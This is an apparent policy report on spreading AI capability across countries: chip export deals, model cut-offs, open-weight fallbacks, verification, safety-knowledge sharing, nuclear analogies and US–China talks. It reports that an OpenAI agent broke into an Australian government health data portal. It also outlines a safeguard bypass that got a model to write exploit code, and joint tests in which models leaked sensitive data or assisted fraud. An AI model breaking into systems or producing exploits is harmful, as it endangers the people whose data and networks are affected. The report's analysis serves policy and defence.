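| Date | Recipients | What the United States approved | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each | Security and reporting requirements, with no details published |
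| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | Advanced chips without a licence | Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 |
| November 2026 | Qatar | 300,000 advanced chips | Up to 200,000 go to data centres that American companies own |

The first approvals required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* cites people familiar with the wider agreements, who said these include terms to keep technology from reaching American adversaries but would not describe the conditions on the chips. G42 had earlier promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain had promised not to buy Huawei's equipment. Business Recorder put the value of 35,000 chips at about $1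 billion. On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many.

The UAE has since gained much wider access. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced chips without a licence. The eight American companies, which include Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, can do the same for their operations there. The rule doesn't limit the number of chips or the size of the models that recipients may train, although general American restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

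G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't explain what becoming an American company would involve. The deadline lets the United States reconsider, but it also gives both companies a reason to import as many chips as they can before then, even if they don't need them yet. Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position because the United States can revoke its licence for a particular product or user.

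The Qatari deal is worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reported that QAI, a state-owned AI company, will get the chips that don't go to American-owned data centres. If QAI gets 100,000 chips that match the GB300, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The United States keeps control of who uses most of the chips by placing them with American companies, so it doesn't have to inspect a foreign owner.

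These deals have caused disputes in Washington. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals, and before the November midterms they promised to investigate if they won Congress. Members of Congress have also questioned both countries' links to China. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and some Emirati state funds still invest in China.

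A partner country can lose access because of an attack as well as a supplier's decision. In March 2026, attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of them. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck another Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, because it helped provide intelligence to the American military. An enemy of the supplier may treat a data centre as a military target even if the host regards it as ordinary business.

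### AI packages and company partnerships

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for a particular country or region. The department chooses which packages the government will promote, and federal lenders can support them. A foreign health ministry, for example, could then buy a working system instead of assembling one.

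However, the support goes to American sellers, and Trump's order does not guarantee that buyers will keep receiving what they have paid for. Sellers also need an export licence wherever other American rules require one. A model running on American servers can be cut off as easily as any other online service, but a buyer whose package includes chips would still have hardware it can put to other uses.

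OpenAI makes its own offers to governments through OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025. The company helps them arrange local data centres, adapts ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and expects partners to invest in Stargate, its larger data centre project. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI is working with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank on Stargate UAE. The companies announced a capacity of one gigawatt, about as much as all the data centres in the Middle East had in late 2026. G42 is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The UAE gets local computing capacity, and OpenAI keeps the weights of its proprietary models.

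Microsoft went further and invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. Its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, which gave the supplier a view of G42's plans that an outside inspector would rarely get. But Microsoft profits when G42 grows, so it has a commercial reason to see those plans favourably.

### Chinese models that nobody can withdraw

A country can download a Chinese open-weight model such as Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi if it wants AI that no foreign government can switch off. Once it has the files, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can take them back. The developers' licences may contain some terms, but nothing like the security checks and reports that the United States requires for chips.

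Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that these models perform comparably to American ones and are much cheaper to run. That is generous at the frontier, where Chinese developers are still three to eight months behind. But a model a few months behind is still a very good fallback. If the US cut off access, a country with such a model would lose some capability but could keep using AI in its hospitals and offices.

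The fallback to open-weight models may not last. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing their weights. The Chinese government could also tell Chinese developers to stop. A country would keep the models it had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind each month.

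Publishing a model's weights is the hardest kind of help to manage safely. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can fix it for everyone at once. If the weights are public, the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Recipients can also remove the model's safeguards or train it for purposes its developer never intended. Yet open weights give countries less reason to start a national project, because they provide most of the benefit of a frontier model at very little cost.

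### The Fable 5 cut-off

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defence against cyberattacks.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get American permission before letting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use either model, according to The Edge Singapore. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and made no exception for allies.

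The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, while its older models stayed available. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

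The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests are right, the order cut off access to Fable 5 while the same capability remained available in a Chinese model that no government could recall.

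On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless requests more often.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also offered government testers earlier access to some new models. These commitments were all to the American government, so foreign customers got the model back with no assurance of keeping it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,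 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Does insecure access lead to national projects?

Supporters of generous access argue that it removes a country's motive to start a national project, and that the threat of losing access creates that motive. The European reaction in June largely fits this argument. A European Commission spokesperson called the order another illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that the order had united European leaders in calling for their own frontier models.

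But Europe already wanted its own AI, and Euronews called the order "yet another boost" to that agenda in *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). The EU also moved closer to the United States within three weeks of the order by joining Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western AI supply chain. Businesses seemed less worried than politicians. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, said in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European firms were putting adoption, productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty.

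European researchers disagreed about how to respond to the cut-off. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible threats in trade policy. Only Rieck's proposal would lead towards a new frontier project.

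The episode is a weak test of the argument because it was short and customers could still use other models. It also affected every foreign country at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The UAE, which has the widest access to American chips in the Gulf, provides some evidence about the effect of good access. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi has been releasing its own Falcon models since 2023, so access hasn't ended the country's ambitions, and more chips make them easier to pursue.

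Cost may explain why anger at the cut-off didn't quickly become a frontier programme. Leicht's plan for a coalition of middle powers would cost about $125 billion a year. If members saw a 10 per cent chance each year of a long cut-off, the project would be worth it as insurance only if the cut-off would cost them more than $1.25 trillion. A supplier's guarantee that reduced the chance to 2 per cent would raise that threshold to $6.25 trillion. Open-weight models also weaken the case by reducing what a cut-off would cost.

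This calculation applies to a government that wants AI for its economy. A government that expects the best AI to decide wars would give up much more for independence, and might not trust any guarantee of access. Reliable access is therefore least likely to dissuade the governments with the strongest motive to race.

### Conditions that might keep access out of a race

Suppliers could attach conditions to their help to stop a recipient from racing, and could accept conditions themselves to give it less reason to race. Most existing conditions are instead meant to keep chips away from China.

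#### Limits on training

A supplier could let a partner country run AI models but not train very large ones. It could limit each customer there to a number of chips similar to the threshold in the November 2026 rule on Chinese companies, which is about 750 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, making frontier training impractical.

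Inspectors could check electricity use, network traffic and customers' bills. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly for weeks, while a company serving customers can use many small groups of chips whose workload rises and falls with demand. Post-training is harder to spot because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. A strict limit would catch more post-training but would also stop a hospital system or a popular app from growing.

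The United States once came closer to monitoring what foreign customers trained. In January 2025, as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, it warned American cloud companies to look for signs of diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign-owned customer and handed over the weights, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The rule also controlled the weights of certain models. The government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed the control on weights and a programme for approving foreign data centres in advance.

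#### Location checks on chips

A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. A server in Abu Dhabi could confirm that a chip had not gone to China, though the chip could still be in part of Iran. Using several servers would narrow the area.

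The location check fails if someone copies the chip's secret key into another device that answers in its place. Owners could also disconnect a chip, so a supplier would have to treat a missing reply as a warning and send an inspector. Even a perfect location check can't show who is using the chip over the internet, or for what. It would reveal smuggling, but not a host country training a frontier model in the building where the chips are supposed to be.

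#### Outside audits

Auditors can count chips, read records and find out who owns a data centre's customers. The November rule relies heavily on such checks. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide customer information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt but must report monthly.

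Checks can also continue after delivery. The November rule requires suppliers to warn foreign buyers that they would need new permission to start serving Chinese companies on a large scale, according to The National Law Review. A supplier could add a similar clause covering a partner's own training. But an operator could hide a customer behind an intermediary or give auditors false records. In the UAE, an American export control officer works with the local authorities, so the checks depend partly on a government whose agencies are among the recipients.

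Governments are also reluctant to let outsiders see their most sensitive work. Estonia keeps copies of important databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's approval. The same desire for secrecy would make it very difficult to audit the UAE's armed forces, the recipients that most need an audit if the fear is a secret national project. Outsiders also can't tell whether a recipient has kept to its terms if those terms are secret. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the idea of publishing the security requirements for G42 and Humain.

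#### Guaranteed supply

Suppliers could also promise to keep providing access. According to Reiners, the EU's top digital official, Roberto Viola, asked for such a guarantee when he went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, but did not get one. The EU had received informal assurances that it would not have to copy American chip controls, but none about its own access to chips or models. In June, leaders at the G7 summit had discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but American controls on frontier models have only tightened since.

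A customer can't test a guarantee of access until a crisis, and a national security order can override a private contract. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Judith Dada therefore wants Europe to build its bargaining power. Governments would make it easy for American companies to build data centres in Europe in return for firm access agreements. Dada wants Europe's share of the world's AI compute to rise from 5 per cent to 20 per cent within five years.

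More data centres wouldn't have kept Fable 5 available in June, because the order applied to foreigners wherever the servers were. They might still make Washington hesitate, since a European government could retaliate against American property. Such threats could make a promise between allies easier to believe, though they would be dangerous between countries already close to conflict.

A guarantee also needs a safety exception. If a model turned out to help people make biological weapons, its developer should be able to withdraw it at once. A supplier could misuse the exception by presenting a political cut-off as a safety measure, so both sides would need to agree in advance on which risks are serious enough to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for attacks on safeguards. It would measure how much capability an attack unlocks beyond existing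 tools, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the attack on Fable 5 would have scored low on added capability.

The United States could make a smaller promise to treat allies like its own citizens. If it judged a model too dangerous for a German company, similar American companies would lose access too. Foreign governments could easily check this by comparing what customers in each country can use. The promise would be harder to enforce for models that go only to vetted partners, because a supplier could find a reason to leave a foreign organisation off the list. In June, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did.

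### Is conditional access just dependence?

Recipients have good reason to say that conditions make them dependent. G42 must become an American company or ask permission to keep its current access. Under the June order, a European firm could lose a model it paid for because of a report it had never seen. Each new condition gives the supplier another ground to end the arrangement, and the recipient usually has no say in whether it has broken the terms.

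American officials reply that seeking independence would leave allies worse off. In a blog post, Jacob Helberg of the State Department called Europe's hopes for technological sovereignty backward and counterproductive. Reiners is more sympathetic to Europe but thinks it exaggerates the danger, because the United States can pressure allies without stopping its most profitable companies from selling to them. Cutting off customers could also push them towards Chinese suppliers.

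Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf depend on each other, since the Gulf has plentiful energy and serves regions that computing in the United States can't easily reach. This makes a complete break unlikely, but partners could still lose access to a particular model. The government issued the June order even though it also hurt a major American company.

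Even a well-supervised partner may not stay out of the race. The Middle East Institute supports the Gulf deals as a way for the United States to build more computing capacity abroad and "outscale China". A country that hosts American data centres under strict conditions may never train a frontier model, but China can still count the chips there as part of the American lead.

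## Does sharing safety knowledge make another country's AI safer?

Governments and companies can also help a country by sharing what they know about preventing accidents and misuse, without supplying chips or models. This costs little, and the helper doesn't have to decide which country deserves to lead. But it only helps if the recipient acts on what it learns, and so far there is much better evidence that governments share this knowledge than that developers use it.

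### What there is to share

The help takes five main forms:

- Evaluation methods are procedures for testing a model, such as how many attempts to allow it and how to score its answers.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model can, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon.
- Incident reports describe what went wrong with an AI system, so that others can look for the same fault.
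- Alignment research can supply better ways to train models and to check what they have learned.
- Training for an AI safety institute teaches a government's own staff to do this work.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of rivals working together on safety. The work might make the most capable AI more powerful everywhere, or help one side catch up. It might also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

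They conclude that verification and protocols carry the least risk. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Rivals can agree in advance on what an inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let members fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what both sides already know.

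An inspector in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a partner who helped write a verification tool could leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They think rivals would find it harder to share computing facilities or evaluations, but they don't advise against trying.

The table below applies Bucknall and colleagues' criteria to the five kinds of help, from least to most sensitive. They did not rate alignment research or institute training separately, so those two rows extend their reasoning.

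| Kind of help | Could it make AI more capable? | What could it reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Rarely | Weaknesses that attackers could use before anyone fixes them |
| General evaluation methods | Slightly, if developers train for higher scores | Very little |
| Training for an institute | Somewhat, because testers learn to draw out a model's full abilities | How the trainer's own tests work |
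| Alignment research | Sometimes a great deal | How a company trains its models |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, because a score gives a careless developer a target | What a government knows about weapons or its own defences |

Testers try to find out the most a model can do, and the tricks they use can become product features. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction in. The best-known example in alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes models follow instructions more reliably and makes them much more useful to customers.

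Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas by reasoning about each one, without measuring past leaks, and they didn't compare the benefits. A government can use the ranking to avoid giving away too much, but the safest thing to share may also be the least useful. For example, a common definition of an incident gives away almost nothing, but it won't make anyone's model safer unless developers also investigate their incidents.

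### Why help a rival avoid accidents?

One country's AI can cause an accident in another. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Nobody in Australia had any say in how OpenAI contained that agent. The United States would have the same problem with a Chinese agent, so it has a selfish reason to want Chinese developers to prevent accidents.

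Safety knowledge can help whichever country leads. A government that wanted to start a crash programme would gain far less from a manual on incident reporting than from 35,000 chips. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States prioritise both its own safety work and cooperation with others over racing.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) supports such cooperation with more reservations. It proposes that American officials concentrate on incident reporting and risk management procedures and avoid technical matters, because discussing those could help China build more capable AI. This would exclude most of the alignment research and testing skill that could make a Chinese model safer.

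### When a safer system causes more accidents

A country that finds AI safer may use more of it. Stafford and colleagues' model of two competing states showed how this kind of risk compensation could make a disaster more likely. In a simpler example with invented numbers, a state deploys ten new AI systems a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. Another country then gives it a method that halves that chance. If the state responds by deploying more than twenty systems a year, it can expect more accidents than before.

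| Situation | Risk per deployment | Deployments a year | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the help | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
| After the help, with the same use | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| After the help, with twice the use | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| After the help, with three times the use | 1% | 30 | 0.3 |

If a safety method halves the risk of each deployment but the state deploys three times as often, expected accidents rise by half. In general, if a method removes a fraction *r* of the risk, expected accidents rise only if the state multiplies its deployments by more than 1/(1 − *r*). A method that removes 90 per cent of the risk would still reduce expected accidents unless the state deployed at least ten times as often, so modest improvements are the easiest to cancel out.

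Deployments would triple only if fear of accidents had been holding the state back. If the state would lose 100 units in an accident, then at a 2 per cent risk it deploys AI only where it expects to gain more than 2 units, and at 1 per cent wherever it expects to gain more than 1. Deployments then triple if twice as many possible uses are worth between 1 and 2 units as are worth more than 2. If a shortage of chips or customers was the limit, safer methods would add very few deployments. For deployments to triple, the state also has to believe that the risk has fallen, and the additional uses have to be about as risky as the old ones.

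A government might knowingly accept this result because it gains from the extra uses. Its neighbours could suffer from the extra accidents without sharing those gains. Misplaced confidence in the method would be worse for everyone. If the method cut the risk by only 20 per cent, but officials thought it had halved the risk and doubled their deployments, expected accidents would rise by 60 per cent.

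Nobody has measured risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when better protected, in national AI programmes. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of new car safety rules by driving less carefully, but later studies of seat belts mostly found that any such effect was much smaller than the benefit. Those findings may not carry over to AI, because developers compete to be first in a way that drivers usually don't. Training chatbots on human feedback is a worrying example, since it made them easier to control and also helped turn them into mass-market products.

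The effect of sharing safety knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. A method that makes a model reliable enough to sell encourages wider use, while a test that reveals a dangerous ability gives officials a reason to wait. A test can still do harm if officials treat a pass as proof that a model is safe.

### Nuclear locks, guards and detectors

Countries have helped one another prevent accidents with a dangerous technology before. The help described here went to countries that already had nuclear weapons, unlike aid with civilian nuclear power.

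In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which are locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off a weapon. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to use something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war, so they described the locks in public and shared their basic design. Bucknall and colleagues note that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The Soviet Union came to use locks too, but it's hard to tell how much American advice contributed.

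Cooperation with Russia after 1991 went much further. The Soviet Union's successor states could barely pay the people guarding their nuclear material. The United States paid for secure storage, safer transport, fences, radiation detectors and better record-keeping. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories visited one another in early 1992. Some of their scientists already knew each other from a 1988 experiment in which each side measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. The work lasted more than two decades, until Russia ended most of it after the two countries fell out over Ukraine in 2014.

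Pakistan accepted less help. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might get hold of its nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, detectors and training for Pakistani staff. The United States didn't provide its locks, because American officials worried about breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Pakistan was also reluctant to show how it used the equipment, so the United States couldn't be sure what its money had achieved.

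*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares historical cases of such transfers using archival records and interviews. Ding argues that a shared interest in preventing accidents isn't enough for a transfer to succeed. A country can pass on a simple device by describing it, but a more complex device requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and can't easily write down. The helper's scientists then need to know something about the recipient's weapons, and the recipient has to trust them with that information. Earlier scientific contact makes that trust easier to build.

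This fits the three cases well. The Soviet Union needed only the idea of a lock, and American and Russian scientists had built trust before they worked inside each other's facilities. Pakistani and American weapons scientists had no comparable relationship. But there are few such cases, and the politics varied along with the technology. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, which would have made cooperation easier whatever the two countries' scientists thought of one another.

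Such contacts can easily lapse, as they have between the United States and China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science and was eager to learn when the two countries resumed scientific ties in the 1970s. Exchanges between their weapons laboratories stopped in the late 1990s after American accusations of spying. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI helped bring experts from both countries together at the centre in July 2026 so that they would keep talking.

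A rival can adopt a common form for reporting AI incidents without showing anyone its models, just as a country could add an early lock to its nuclear weapons without revealing their design. Making a particular frontier model safer is more like fitting a modern lock inside someone else's weapon, because the helper would have to study the model. Its developer might reasonably suspect spying or sabotage.

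We can't tell from the nuclear record whether better safeguards lead countries to take more risks (risk compensation). Observers believed that Pakistan stored its weapons partly disassembled, which made theft or accidental use less likely. Good locks might have persuaded its officers that they could safely keep the weapons ready to fire, but Pakistan didn't get the locks.

### The network of safety institutes

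Most organised sharing in AI takes place among governments on good terms with the United States. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain coordinates the network, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

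Members learn largely by testing models together. They held a first exercise in November 2024 and a second in February 2025, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents, and all the members except the United States took part.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes tests of two models on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Singapore led this half of the exercise, which checked whether the models leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud. The models passed about 40 per cent of the time in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. Even for the most favourable combinations of model and risk, pass rates reached only 60 to 70 per cent,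 compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that a model that is safe in conversation can still be unsafe when it carries out tasks.

The testers also tried using two other AI models as graders. Their grades differed from human grades 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. A new institute that relied on automatic grading to save money would therefore have missed some unsafe behaviour.

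Britain led the other half of the exercise, which covered hacking. Testers found that faults in the test software had affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed. Some of those failures may not have reflected the models' abilities, so a government reading the scores could have underestimated how dangerous the models were. People who have never run such a test can easily miss problems like these. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, contributed tasks to the exercise and checked results in Kiswahili, so its staff gained the kind of practical experience that Ding considers hard to pass on in writing.

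In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which covers how outside evaluators can choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes advice from the Canadian institute, which favours openness about methods but would withhold data on hacking and on biological and other weapons, as well as ways around a model's safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues draw a similar line. However, the guide's advice on drawing out abilities is the kind of knowledge they consider sensitive, and developers in any country can read it.

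Good testers also need access to models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked the two companies not to give Britain's institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, although it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

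The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident of testing the latest models but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the best-funded institute of its kind can lose access, a newer one in a smaller country can't count on keeping it.

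### How far China takes part

China isn't a member of the network, and no Chinese institute helped run the third exercise, although Mandarin was one of its nine languages. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* reported that the China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's representative in talks with foreign institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association as more of a platform for engagement than a system for supervising developers.

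China has people who could take part in technical work. CAICT, a state-backed research academy and member of the association, invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. University researchers already cooperate widely. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, although Americans did most of their AI safety research without foreign co-authors. The obstacles are mainly political. The Carnegie Endowment pointed to hawkish attitudes in both countries and to Washington's preference for talking about AI's opportunities.

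Official talks between the United States and China began in 2024, when an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. The Chinese side treated this as an academic concern and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. This resembles Pakistan's suspicion of the locks, and it weakens the argument that safety help can't provoke anyone. Still, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

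Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the talks in 2026. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Before their November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share good practices for testing models before release (Business Standard, 2026, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*).

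The channel falls within the area that both RAND and Bucknall and colleagues consider safest, but it needs reporting rules as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on, and probably hire technical staff. The American AI task force took a step towards this in October by telling developers to report security incidents. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

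America and China also have little trust in each other. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that in early September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through "malicious campaigns", which China denied. A Chinese company might hesitate to report a failure if American agencies could use the details in another accusation.

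In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They want a register that doesn't depend on two rivals trusting each other. It would eventually become public, giving smaller countries the same warnings as the leading powers.

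### Have developers changed what they do?

The network's accounts of its exercises and of the Seoul meeting mention no developer that changed or delayed a model as a result. The exercises were designed to improve testing methods, not to produce such changes. The testers also hid the names of the models, so outsiders can't check whether a developer later fixed the faults the testers found.

China has adopted some of the same safety ideas as other countries. Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, and the government published a second version of its safety framework in 2025, according to China Daily. Foreign contacts may have encouraged this, but Chinese officials also had their own reasons. Chinese developers still publish few safety results.

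Anthropic added a filter to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's report, which is the clearest case of a shared finding changing a product. But the American government's order had already forced the model offline, so Anthropic had another strong reason to act. OpenAI, by contrast, released Astra even though its testers couldn't tell whether it was safe.

The British and American institutes could learn more by retesting Kimi K3's successors with the same simulated attack, and they could publish the comparison. If the newer models refused to take part, that would show that Moonshot had strengthened its safeguards, and the institutes could then ask the company whether their findings had contributed.

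## Can technology be traded for restraint, as was tried with nuclear power?

Governments usually want something in return for giving up a dangerous technology. In a technology-sharing bargain, a leading state supplies useful technology, and the recipient promises not to pursue a related technology that is much more dangerous. The nuclear powers offered other countries help with reactors in exchange for promises not to build nuclear weapons. A similar bargain over AI would make help conditional on restraint, so a recipient that started racing would lose the help.

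### Why two rivals might keep the bargain

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), ask when two rival states would keep such a bargain with nobody to enforce it. In their model, each state builds up knowledge of ordinary AI one discovery at a time. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, an advance so large that it ends the race, but neither state knows which one. Each round has four steps:

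1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a state reaches transformative AI, the race ends. The winner gains in every later round, and the loser pays a cost in every later round.
4. Otherwise, the state that knows more decides how much to share.

Ordinary knowledge is also valuable. The leader keeps the whole benefit of anything it knows unless the other state knows it too, in which case the two split the benefit.

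Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, the bargain ends for good and they race.

Both are tempted to cheat, the laggard by doing research to try to reach transformative AI first and the leader by keeping its older knowledge to itself. In Stafford and Trager's main example, each piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 a round, and sharing one lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later round. If a gain loses 5 per cent of its value for each round of delay, those losses add up to 8.55, equivalent to more than eight rounds of research.

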